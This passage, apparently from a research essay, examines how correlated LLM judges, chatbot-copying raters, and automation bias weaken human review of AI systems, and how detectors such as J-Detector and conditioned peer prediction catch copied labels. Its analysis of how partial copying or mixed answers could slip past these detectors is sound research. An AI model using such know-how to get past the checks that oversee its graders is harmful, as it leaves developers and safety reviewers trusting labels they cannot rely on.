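People's errors overlap less than models' errors do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters, depending on the task, about twice the figure for the nine models.

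Labels can be accurate even when the effective number of judges is low. GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok together count as only 1.4 judges, but their majority vote was right on 93% of the 400 pairs in that test. Five smaller models made more varied mistakes and counted as 2.8 judges, yet their majority was right on only 71%. The effective number measures how much a second or third judge adds, not how accurate the first one was. Even a panel of highly correlated judges can sometimes beat every one of its members, as *SynthAVE*'s did.

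### Why high agreement can be a warning

Vendors often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality, but agreement can rise when raters copy a chatbot's answers, even though less of the data then comes from people. If 70% of people prefer A in a comparison, two raters who make their own judgments will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If each rater instead has a 40% chance of copying a chatbot that always picks A, they will agree about 70% of the time.

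Unanimity can mislead as well. The nine judges from seven families all agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts contradicted the majority of human annotators. If the judges had erred independently, the figure would have been only about 0.02%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that counting every vote as separate evidence can also change a conclusion. In one set of comparisons between stronger and weaker answers, 28% were statistically significant only because the calculation ignored the judges' shared errors.

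*RoPoLL* (2026) offers a less certain example. Thirteen LLM judges' scores correlated at 0.49 on two datasets that people had labelled and at 0.71 on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled. The paper links the higher figure to GPT-4's role, but the datasets also contain different questions and answers, some of which may be easier to agree on.

High agreement also has innocent causes. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, clearer instructions sharply raised the students' agreement. A vendor should be more suspicious if agreement rises without the instructions changing, particularly on questions of taste, where people normally differ.

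The same reasoning applies to sign-offs. If three red-teamers each submit a chatbot's severity rating as their own, their manager sees three experts in agreement, although the three ratings may provide little more evidence than one. But the correlations above come from labelling tasks, so a figure like 1.4 can't be applied directly to a safety review.

### When another person made the judgment

When someone else uses a rater's account, as in the account trade that AlgorithmWatch investigated, the judgments may have none of the chatbot biases. But the record may give the wrong country, language or profession for the person who made them.

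Suppose a developer wants to know whether Canadians and Kenyans differ in how blunt they like a chatbot to be, and 70% of Canadians and 50% of Kenyans actually prefer the blunter of two replies. If Kenyans using rented accounts supplied 30% of the "Canadian" labels, the measured figure for Canada would be 64% (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50%). The gap between the countries would shrink from 20 points to 14, and the developer might decide that one style suits both. Weighting can make this worse. If the developer has few Canadian raters and counts each of their labels five times to compensate, each false label also counts five times.

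When someone without the credited professional's expertise makes the judgment, the harm depends on how much the question requires that expertise. A layperson using a nurse's account can probably tell that an answer about bandages is badly written, but is much less likely to notice that a fluent answer gives a dangerous dose. Catching such errors may be the only reason the developer wanted a nurse. The same applies to an audit or red-team report that readers trust because it carries a specialist's name.

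If several people rent accounts, they may still judge independently, so the effective number of raters doesn't necessarily fall. But if one person answers through five accounts and makes the same errors each time, the correlation between the accounts' errors (ρ) is 1, and the five accounts count as one rater. The dataset then loses as much independent evidence as if all five raters had copied the same chatbot's answers.

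### Does copying lead to model collapse?

Model collapse is the deterioration of models that learn from the output of earlier models. In the best-known experiments, which Shumailov and colleagues published in Nature in 2024, each generation of a language model trained on text written by the previous one. Unusual kinds of text disappeared first, and the output of later generations was more repetitive and garbled.

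A copied preference label adds no text to a dataset and only records which of two existing answers is better. A model has usually written both answers, even when a person chooses between them. The experiments on collapse therefore don't show what copied labels do. The closest comparison here is in *Preference Leakage*, where training on a model's text gave a score of 23.6% and training on its choices gave 5.2%. That experiment measured bias after one round of training, not a decline over many rounds.

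The bias from copying could still build up if contractors take each year's labels from a chatbot that learned from the previous year's. A simple calculation suggests that this need not end in collapse. In the earlier example, the first dataset records a 50% preference for A. If contractors keep copying a quarter of the labels, and each new chatbot picks A exactly as often as the last dataset did, the next two datasets record 57.5% and then 59.4%, because the real labels gradually bring the figure back towards 60%.

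If each chatbot instead always picked the answer most people preferred, the recorded preference would settle at 70%. That would exaggerate the majority's taste, but the exaggeration would not grow. The danger is greater if almost no real human labels remain to correct the error. It is also greater when contractors paste in critiques or example answers written by a chatbot, because the developer may then train on generated text, as in the experiments on collapse.

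### Models that learned well from AI labels

Developers have trained good models with AI labels, which is the strongest evidence against treating those labels as poor. In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google trained one summarising model with human preference labels and another with labels from a language model. People preferred each model's summaries to the starting model's about 70% of the time, and did not clearly favour either trained model over the other. Anthropic's constitutional AI also used AI labels for harmlessness.

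Better models may also have fewer biases that set them apart from human judges. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, built a detector that uses biases, such as favoring length and complexity, to tell LLM judgments from human ones. It had more difficulty with models that people rate highly. This suggests that those models judge more like people, although it doesn't rule out biases that the detector didn't measure.

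Two models could win equally often and still behave differently, for example if one writes longer answers and the other hedges more. The Google researchers also knew which labels came from a model, while a developer whose labels were secretly copied from one would not.

Knowing the source can even make it possible to undo the bias. In the earlier example, a developer who knew that a quarter of the labels came from a judge that prefers A 20% of the time could recover the human preference:

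(50% − 0.25 × 20%) / 0.75 = 60%

If the records credit every label to a person, the developer sees only the 50%.

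## Biases when a human decides with AI help

A chatbot's verdict may change a rater's decision even when the rater makes up their own mind after reading it. The errors in the rater's label then depend partly on which advice they accept, unlike the errors in a copied label, which all come from the chatbot. Researchers often study this by secretly controlling whether the advice is right.

### How a suggestion changes a judgment

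Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to rate products such as a camera and a dog leash. Each person read an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, and the researchers randomised which came first. They had rewritten Amazon's summaries to give each product a favourable and an unfavourable version. Opinions moved towards the summary by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people read it first, and by about 0.4 points when they read it after the reviews. The reviews had a similar influence whether people read them first or second.

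The participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. A manager who reads an AI summary before the test transcripts could likewise believe that they based their decision on the transcripts. But reviews that contradicted the summary did change people's minds, so original evidence can still correct a first impression if people read it.

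AI help also affects what people look at. Suppose a tool flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts, and those 50 include eight of the ten that contain dangerous behaviour. A reviewer who reads only the flagged transcripts will find at most eight, however carefully they read. Reading 100 of the unflagged transcripts at random would give them only about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the other two. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* reports that AI assistance led pathologists to miss some cancers, and that young pathologists were the most vulnerable.

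Advice can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong. In one experiment with 812 people, access to the model cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% when no money was at stake. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76.

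People could always decline to answer, but the share of questions they declined fell from 17% to 1%. In a later experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and the share fell from 35% to 1%. Because the advice was deliberately wrong, these experiments don't show what good advice would have done. An auditor who can't tell whether a company ran a test properly should report that, but the experiments suggest that a fluent AI answer may make them less likely to.

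### Results for right and wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested both kinds of advice. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

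About a third of the participants worked alone and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The others could consult ChatGPT, which followed hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. They got 71.0% right when ChatGPT was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. These figures include the nearly half of the puzzles on which people never consulted it. When people did consult it, they followed correct answers 93% of the time and wrong answers 80% of the time.

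The people who chose to consult the chatbot may have been unusually trusting, so the 80% might not hold for everyone. But wrong advice was assigned to puzzles at random, so the advice itself must have caused most of the gap between 71.0% and 31.5%. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot available and 65% without it, and it was not clearly lower among people who had faced more wrong answers.

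*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to commercial labelling, where an AI system often proposes a label and a person confirms or corrects it. The researchers showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it, presented as "according to the AI", and people had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, including the errors.

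People caught 82% of the errors in which the figure had the wrong digits and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those they could recognise only by understanding the rules about which emissions count. A person can find a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but to find a misapplied rule they have to do the original task. People also rejected some good advice. Only 21% accepted the figure suggested for one table, which was correct for a technical reason that few of them knew. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their results don't show how many of these mistakes people would have made anyway.

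Researchers can measure how much AI advice changes people's answers even on subjective questions, where the advice can't be divided into right and wrong. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment with New Yorkers' conversations about health and vaccines, the majority of unaided workers chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. In the groups that saw the suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87% of them. Unaided workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of 200 excerpts, while one group that had help found it in 19, so an analyst using that group's labels would count the theme nearly five times as often.

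The workers who had help were no faster but felt more confident. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the change.

### Whether expertise protects people

Crowd workers know little about emissions accounting, but Dratsch and colleagues tested whether specialists resist wrong advice in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on a standard scale for how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

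| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced but still misread over half the images. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong on purpose, so the results don't show how often a real product would mislead a hospital's radiologists.

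Teaching experience helped less in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and crowd workers 75.5%. The two groups did not differ significantly when they worked without AI.

Attitude to AI may matter as well as knowledge. In Beck and colleagues' study, people who had expressed more scepticism about AI a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The team points out that AI researchers tend to view AI favourably and so might miss errors when they evaluate AI systems. They did not test this, and none of these experiments involved red-teamers, auditors or executives. If it is true, an AI company's staff would be poorly suited to checking an AI grader's work, even though they know more about AI graders than almost anyone.

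### A human check that adds a quarter of a point

Suppose an AI system is right 85% of the time. A person sees its answer before deciding, and ends up right in 95% of the cases where the AI was right and 30% of the cases where it was wrong. Their joint accuracy is:

0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 30% = 80.75% + 4.5% = 85.25%

The person has added a quarter of a percentage point. In 10,000 cases, the results would be:

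| | Person ends up right | Person ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (8,500 cases) | 8,075 | 425 |
| AI wrong (1,500 cases) | 450 | 1,050 |

The person corrects 450 of the AI's errors but introduces 425 new ones. Of the 1,475 errors that remain, 1,050 (about 71%) came from the AI.

That might be acceptable if the developer only wanted accurate answers, although it would have paid a lot for very little. It is much worse if the person was supposed to be an independent check. Someone who never sees the AI's answer and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is right, would be less accurate than the assisted person. But if each question has two possible answers, they would disagree with the AI on 1,200 of its 1,500 errors, while the assisted person disagrees on only 450.

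A reviewer's agreement with the AI is also stronger evidence that the AI is right when the reviewer judges independently. The unaided person agrees with the AI in 7,100 cases and is wrong in 300 of them, about 4%. The assisted person agrees in 9,125 cases and is wrong in 1,050 of them, about 12%. A company could truthfully report that its reviewers had confirmed 91% of the AI's verdicts, and a reader who assumed they had judged independently would be far too reassured. However, the unaided person also disagrees with the AI in 1,700 cases where the AI was right, and someone has to check those.

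A better AI system doesn't solve the problem. If the system were right 99% of the time and the person behaved as before, joint accuracy would be 94.35%, nearly five percentage points below the system alone. To avoid lowering accuracy, the person could reject at most about three in a thousand correct answers. In practice they would probably learn to accept almost everything and so be of little use when the system failed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that over-reliance of this kind "could negate the benefit of having a human in the loop".

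### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The most obvious remedy is for people to record a verdict before they see the AI's. In a randomised experiment, trainee teachers who wrote down their own plan and their reasons for it before reading an AI recommendation were less susceptible to misleading advice (*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*). In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, and they took no longer when they made a provisional decision first.

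The drawback is that people can anchor on their own answer instead. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested a system that showed people its advice only when it contradicted their initial answer. People kept their answer 84% of the time when they were right and the advice was wrong, but also 41% of the time when they were wrong and the advice was right. Overall, they were no more accurate than people who saw the advice in the usual way.

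People are less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they are more confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching, so someone who would otherwise switch half the time would switch about 37% of the time. This held after the researchers controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, which suggests that confidence made people more likely to keep their wrong answers as well as their correct ones. The analysis covered only 27 people, and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

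*Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in making decisions, also cites findings that making people think first can worsen automation bias, so the remedy doesn't work everywhere. But it still gives the developer a first verdict made without AI help, which the developer can keep as a separate label even if the person later changes their mind.

The AI also has to judge independently of the human. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which an AI system gave clinicians either a first or a second opinion. In the 58 cases the researchers examined, the AI's suggestions included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when it answered first, and 48% of the time when it had already seen those diagnoses. A red-teamer who tells a chatbot their severity rating and asks whether it agrees may therefore learn very little if it says yes.

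### Explanations, confidence scores and warnings

Jain and colleagues tested whether showing people an AI's reasons helps them spot bad ones, using the 280 sentences about which their AI fact-checker was least confident. The table compares workers who had no help, workers who saw only search results and quotations, and workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict.

| What workers saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
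|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

The reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped less but did no measurable harm. A worker can use a quotation from a reliable website even if the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Similarly, in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors' diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse when a model gave them a biased answer, and seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the effect.

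Showing workers the AI's uncertainty did not solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues showed some workers the verdict with a confidence score, which was about 62% or lower on all of these sentences. Those workers still did significantly worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong. A worker who sees a score of 60% can infer that the verdict may well be wrong, but still has to find the error without help from the score.

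Warnings have often failed to stop people from relying too much on AI. In a study by Jain and colleagues, workers relied too much on the AI even though their screens warned them in several places that its information could be misleading. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed incorrect advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. Schroeder and colleagues told one group of workers that the suggestions they saw came from AI, and that group adopted them about as readily as the other workers did. These results support Laux and Ruschemeier's doubts about the AI Act's requirement that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias.

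It matters who has to give reasons. The trainee teachers wrote theirs before they saw any advice, but many review forms ask for extra work only from people who disagree. Beck and colleagues tested a version of this by requiring half of their participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Their overall accuracy was about the same as the others' (68% against 66%) because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but they would be less useful to a developer who had hired them to catch errors. A form that requires a paragraph to refuse and a click to approve could have the same effect on a safety reviewer. The researchers suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct them.

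### Pay, feedback and deadlines

Financial incentives alone have had modest effects. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some people 10 cents for each correct answer about films and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. These people asked for advice slightly less often, and the share of correct answers among those with access to AI rose from 10% to 17%, still well below the 33% that people without AI achieved for the same payments. In a study by Beck and colleagues, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

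Shaw and Nave had more success when they combined payment with immediate feedback. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among those who got neither payment nor feedback.

But people also do better without AI when they have a reason to try. In the same experiment, pay and feedback raised accuracy on an unaided puzzle from 42% to 64%, and accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice from 31% to 46%. Although the motivated group resisted wrong advice more often, the advice lowered their accuracy more compared with working unaided, by about 19 points versus about 12 in the ordinary group.

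Because participants received the payments and the feedback together, we can't tell from the experiment which one mattered. Feedback seems more likely, since it exposes the chatbot's mistakes and the smaller payments in other studies did little by themselves. A data vendor could give feedback by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows, but someone who approves a few models a year will rarely get any.

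Deadlines make it harder to catch wrong AI advice. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some people had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Among those who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice fell from 20% to 12%. Their accuracy on puzzles with correct advice also fell, from 80% to 71%, but it fell even more among people who hardly used the chatbot. A reviewer facing a launch date would therefore have good reason to use an AI summary, but would be less likely to notice a mistake in it.

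### When AI help is worth having

Wrong advice did harm in most of these experiments, but advice that is usually right can still make people more accurate on average. If correct advice raises accuracy by G points and wrong advice lowers it by L points, then help pays off when the AI is right more often than:

L / (G + L)

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, G was 25.2 and L was 14.3, so the chatbot needed to be right only about 36% of the time. The table applies the same calculation to three other studies, including *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, in which people interpreted medical images before and after seeing an AI system's feedback. The face-matching figures are calculated from how often people changed their answers.

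| Task | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | AI must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, chatbot available | +25.2 points | −14.3 points | 36% |
| Medical images, all participants | +13.4 | −4.8 | 26% |
| Medical images, students | +13.0 | −9.6 | 42% |
| Face matching, advice only after a contradiction | +6.3 | −12.0 | 66% |
| Fact-checking, quotations without a verdict | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) | No minimum |

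The face-matching threshold is high because people were already good at the task. They were right in 89% of the cases where the advice was correct, so the advice could add little. AI help is most useful on tasks that people do badly alone and the AI does well, and a growing number of labelling tasks are like this. The thresholds are only rough, because people may trust an AI system more as it improves, and wrong advice would then do more damage.

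A developer that wants accurate training labels can reasonably use the last column to decide whether to provide AI help, but the losses from wrong advice matter more for a safety reviewer.

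## Detecting AI judgments from the answers alone

A developer who suspects that a chatbot made some of the preference labels in a dataset may have only the labels to examine. The vendor may have kept no record of how its contractors worked, or the data may come from an old project. Researchers have developed methods for this situation, but these methods all depend on patterns across many judgments.

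### Why text detectors fail on a bare choice

Text detectors look for statistical patterns in wording. A contractor who marks answer A as better leaves no wording to analyze, and the mark looks the same whether it came from a person or from ChatGPT. Even with peer reviews, which contain far more evidence, Yu and colleagues (2026) found it difficult to identify AI-written text in individual reviews (*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*).

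Some judgments contain more information than others. A choice between two answers has only two possible values, but five ratings on a five-point scale can form 3,125 combinations. People and models may favour different combinations, and a detector could learn from those differences.

In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li and colleagues built JD-Bench, a dataset of judgments by people and by 20 language models on the same material. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used in text detectors, to tell the two apart, and compared it with J-Detector, which they designed for this task. Each test used a batch of four judgments, either all from people or all from AI. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

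| Dataset | What the judge provides | RoBERTa | J-Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Five ratings of a chatbot's answer | 98.1 | 99.5 |
| NeurIPS reviews | Five ratings of a research paper | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| HelpSteer3 | One preference between two answers | 50.9 | 74.0 |
| ANTIQUE | One ranking of three passages by relevance | 30.0 | 82.6 |

RoBERTa detected AI judgments well from five ratings but poorly from a single preference or ranking, and adding the judged text to its input didn't help. Asking a language model directly whether a person or an AI had made the judgments worked about as well as guessing.

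### How J-Detector works

J-Detector combines each judge's scores or choice with information about the text being judged. This includes measurements of the text, such as its length, range of vocabulary, readability, sentence structure and use of hedging words like "possibly". It also includes ratings by another language model, Qwen3-8B, of the text's style, wording and format, and of the qualities that the original judge had to assess. When the judge compared two answers, the detector can also use the differences between them.

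These inputs let the detector use the known biases of LLM judges, such as how they react to length and confident language. Repeated votes for the more polished of two answers are more typical of some models than of people, though a single such vote is unremarkable. Because LLM judges share biases, a model may have made a contractor's choices if they follow Qwen's ratings more closely than people's choices usually do.

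In the version reported in the table, the classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the inputs, such as whether the chosen answer was much longer. Training requires judgments whose source is already known, and Li and colleagues had more than 60,000 of these for each dataset.

For each judgment, the classifier produces a number, z, that is higher if an AI probably made it. If p is the estimated probability of an AI judge, then z = ln(p / (1 − p)). J-Detector adds these numbers over the batch:

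batch score = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ

Suppose every judgment in a batch looks 60% likely to come from an AI, so each z is about 0.41. Four of them add up to 1.62, or a probability of 84%. Sixteen add up to about 6.5, or more than 99%. Weak evidence can therefore become strong if the judgments are independent and mostly point the same way.

Detection is harder on real judgments. On HelpSteer3, F1 rose from 63.9 with one judgment to 85.0 with sixteen. If false alarms and misses were equally common, an F1 of 85 would mean that people had made the judgments in about 15% of the flagged batches and that the detector had missed about 15% of the AI batches. Most vendors would not want to dismiss contractors with that many false alarms.

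### What makes AI judgments harder to detect

Li and colleagues also derived a formula for how detectable a batch should be:

detectability = 1 − exp(−β × m × d × ln S × Δ²)

Here m is the number of judgments in the batch, d is the number of ratings in each judgment, and S is the number of levels on the rating scale. Δ measures how much the AI's judgments differ from people's overall, and β is a constant that depends on the dataset and the model.

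As the formula predicts, detection got worse when the detector had fewer ratings or a coarser scale. When it saw only one of the five NeurIPS ratings, its F1 fell from 97.2 to 72.3. HelpSteer3 normally uses a seven-point scale, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". When the researchers reduced this to three options (one response is better, the other is better, or they tie), F1 fell from 72.9 to 57.7. A developer that asks its raters only for A, B or a tie should expect an F1 closer to 57.7.

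The formula is a poorer guide to how large the differences will be. Without β and Δ, it gives about 32 for four HelpSteer2 judgments (4 × 5 × ln 5) and about 31 for sixteen HelpSteer3 judgments (16 × 1 × ln 7). The two batches should therefore contain similar amounts of evidence, but F1 was 99.5 for HelpSteer2 and 85.0 for HelpSteer3. The models may have used HelpSteer2's rating scales very differently from the human raters. If so, the near-perfect result could depend partly on the researchers' prompt, and a contractor who first showed the chatbot a few human ratings might be harder to catch.

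Because the formula squares Δ, a detector needs four times as many judgments when the difference between AI and human judgments is halved. Li and colleagues found that models that ranked higher on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' answers, were harder to detect. Larger models were also harder to detect than smaller ones from the same family, and reasoning models were harder to detect than standard ones. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5-mini, are now old, so J-Detector would probably do worse against the chatbots that contractors use today.

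A model that is hard to detect for this reason also distorts the data less. But workers who copy from it would still reduce the number of independent views, and J-Detector can't detect this because it never compares one worker with another.

Contractors may also use different chatbots. When Li and colleagues mixed judgments from several models, detection F1 on HelpSteer2 fell from 99.8 to 66.9, even though the training data contained the same mixture. The drop on the NeurIPS reviews was smaller, perhaps because models share more biases when they judge research papers.

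The tests also do not cover a contractor who copies only some answers, since every batch was entirely human or entirely AI. Suppose each AI judgment adds 0.4 to the batch score on average and each human judgment subtracts 0.4. A batch of sixteen with four copied judgments would score 4 × 0.4 − 12 × 0.4 = −3.2, and the detector would classify it as human.

A vendor that collects written critiques as well as ratings can detect AI judgments better by examining both. Li and colleagues tested this on peer reviews with only 60 training examples, as might happen early in a project. J-Detector scored 64.4, a text detector 67.2, and the two together 74.6.

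Work from 2026 adds little direct evidence about the method. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, recommends detecting automated judgments as a way to audit evaluations, but the evidence it cites for J-Detector is the original results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) shows that enough answers can identify a model. It correctly identified 13 of 14 models using 500 selected questions. But those answers came directly from the models, and a contractor who only occasionally copies a model's answers would leave a much fainter pattern.

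### Agreement that a chatbot can't explain

*Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang et al., NeurIPS 2025) presents a method called conditioned peer prediction, which needs no training examples. It builds on peer prediction, a family of methods that score workers by comparing their answers with other workers' when nobody knows the right answers. To avoid rewarding people who copy from the same chatbot, it gives credit only for agreement that a chatbot's answers can't explain.

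The requester, who commissioned the labels, first asks a language model the same questions and calls its answers Z. Each worker's score then comes from these steps:

1. Sort the questions by Z, so that those to which the model answered "yes" form one group and those to which it answered "no" form another.
2. Take a question that the worker answered, and choose at random a second worker who also answered it. Add one point if they gave the same answer.
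3. Choose at random a question in the same group that the second worker answered. Subtract one point if the second worker's answer to it matches the first worker's answer to the original question.
4. Repeat this for all the worker's questions, average the points within each group, and weight each group by its share of the questions.

The subtraction removes agreement that would occur anyway. If only 5% of comments are toxic, two workers who always answer "not toxic" will agree every time without reading anything. They will also agree on mismatched questions every time, so they score zero.

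When there are more than two possible answers, the method counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would produce. For answers h and l, among the questions where Z is k, it calculates:

D(h, l) = P(first worker says h and second says l | Z = k) − P(first says h | Z = k) × P(second says l | Z = k)

A pair of answers counts as agreement if D is positive. A worker's expected score within a group is then the sum of the positive values of D.

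Suppose that, among the questions where Z is "yes", two honest workers both say yes 60% of the time, both say no 20% of the time, and disagree 20% of the time. Each says yes to 70% of the questions. They agree 80% of the time on the same question and 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time on mismatched questions, so each scores 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. The formula also gives 0.22, since D is 0.60 − 0.49 = 0.11 for two yeses and 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11 for two noes.

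A worker who copies the model says yes to every question in this group. An honest colleague agrees with the copier 70% of the time, whether their answers are to the same question or to different ones, so the copier scores zero.

To see what conditioning on Z achieves, suppose that Z is "yes" for half of all questions and "no" for the other half, where the same pattern is reversed. The table compares the scores with those from the same method without Z, which draws its mismatched questions from the whole dataset.

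| Pair of workers | Score without Z | Score conditioned on Z |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| An honest worker and a copier | 0.20 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 0.50 | 0 |

Without Z, a copier scores lower than an honest worker when fewer than a quarter of their colleagues copy, and higher when more than a quarter do. Above that share, a vendor that paid bonuses for these scores would be rewarding people for using the chatbot.

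### Tests with simulated cheaters

Zhang and colleagues used a set of 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot answers. Two ordinary raters and two experts, all recruited through Prolific, had labelled each comparison. Raters had labelled about 180 comparisons each, on average. The researchers replaced some raters with simulated cheaters. Some copied a language model on every question, others answered at random, and others nearly always gave the most common label. Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of the raters.

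The researchers measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen honest worker gets a better score than a randomly chosen cheater. A perfect method has an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a method below 0.5 tends to rank cheaters above honest workers.

The table includes expectation-maximisation, an older method that estimates the right answers and each worker's reliability, using each estimate to improve the other. The middle column gives each method's 10th-percentile AUC across trials.

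| Method | Average AUC, GPT-4 cheaters | Worst tenth, GPT-4 cheaters | Average AUC, GPT-3.5 cheaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Peer prediction without Z | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned peer prediction | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

When cheaters copied GPT-4, conditioning on Z raised the average AUC from 0.70 to 0.85 and prevented the worst failures. Expectation-maximisation did better against GPT-3.5, probably because GPT-3.5's answers were different enough from people's that copiers could be detected without Z. The advantage of conditioning was small for judgments of whether social media comments were toxic (0.91 with GPT-4 cheaters, against 0.89 without Z). Conditioning therefore seems most useful when the chatbot's judgments are similar to people's, which is also when J-Detector performs worst.

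These results come from favourable conditions. The requester took Z from the same model that the cheaters had copied. The researchers also had to assume that all the original raters were honest, although some may have used chatbots. All five models are now old, so the AUC of 0.85 may not hold for current ones.

A requester usually won't know which chatbot its workers use. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each worker separately with several models' answers and keeping the lowest score. An honest worker should do reasonably well whichever model's answers are used, while a copier should do badly with at least one. The researchers tested this with cheaters who chose between two models that the requester also had, and it remained the most robust method. They did not test it with cheaters who used a model the requester had not thought of.

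When 15% of the workers copied a model, the requester generally needed Z for only half of the questions to beat the version without Z.

### Workers who mix their own answers with a chatbot's

The method is mathematically guaranteed to give honest work the highest expected score, but only under certain assumptions. The questions must be similar and independent, and the workers interchangeable. After allowing for Z, honest workers must agree with one another more than copiers agree with honest workers or with other copiers. The requester must also know which pairs of answers count as agreement.

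The last of these conditions usually held when Z came from the copied model, but it failed for GPT-4 on the preference data. On the researchers' measure of shared information, two sets of GPT-4 answers still had 0.256 in common after allowing for a third set, compared with 0.225 for two people's answers. Copiers could therefore outscore honest workers if most workers used GPT-4. The method probably still worked in the tests because at most a fifth of the raters copied a model, so a copier's randomly chosen colleague was rarely another copier.

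The guarantee covers workers who answer some questions themselves and copy or guess the rest, but not workers who combine their own view of a question with the chatbot's answer. A calculation shows how such workers can benefit. Suppose that, among the questions where Z is "no", honest workers and chatbots each say no 80% of the time. Two honest workers both say no 72% of the time and two chatbots 70%, and the honest answers are otherwise unrelated to the chatbots'. Two honest workers then score 0.16, more than the 0.12 that two copiers score.

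Suppose that two workers each consult a chatbot and say yes if either they or the chatbot would say yes. Each says no 64% of the time, and both say no 0.72 × 0.70 = 50.4% of the time. They agree 72.8% of the time when they answer the same question and 53.9% of the time when their questions are mismatched, so they score about 0.19, more than if they had worked alone. Their answers reflect both the agreement between people and any agreement between chatbots that Z does not remove.

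A single worker who did this among honest colleagues would score about 0.13, slightly below an honest score but far above the zero that someone who copied everything would get. The requester would struggle to tell this worker from an honest one who was a little careless.

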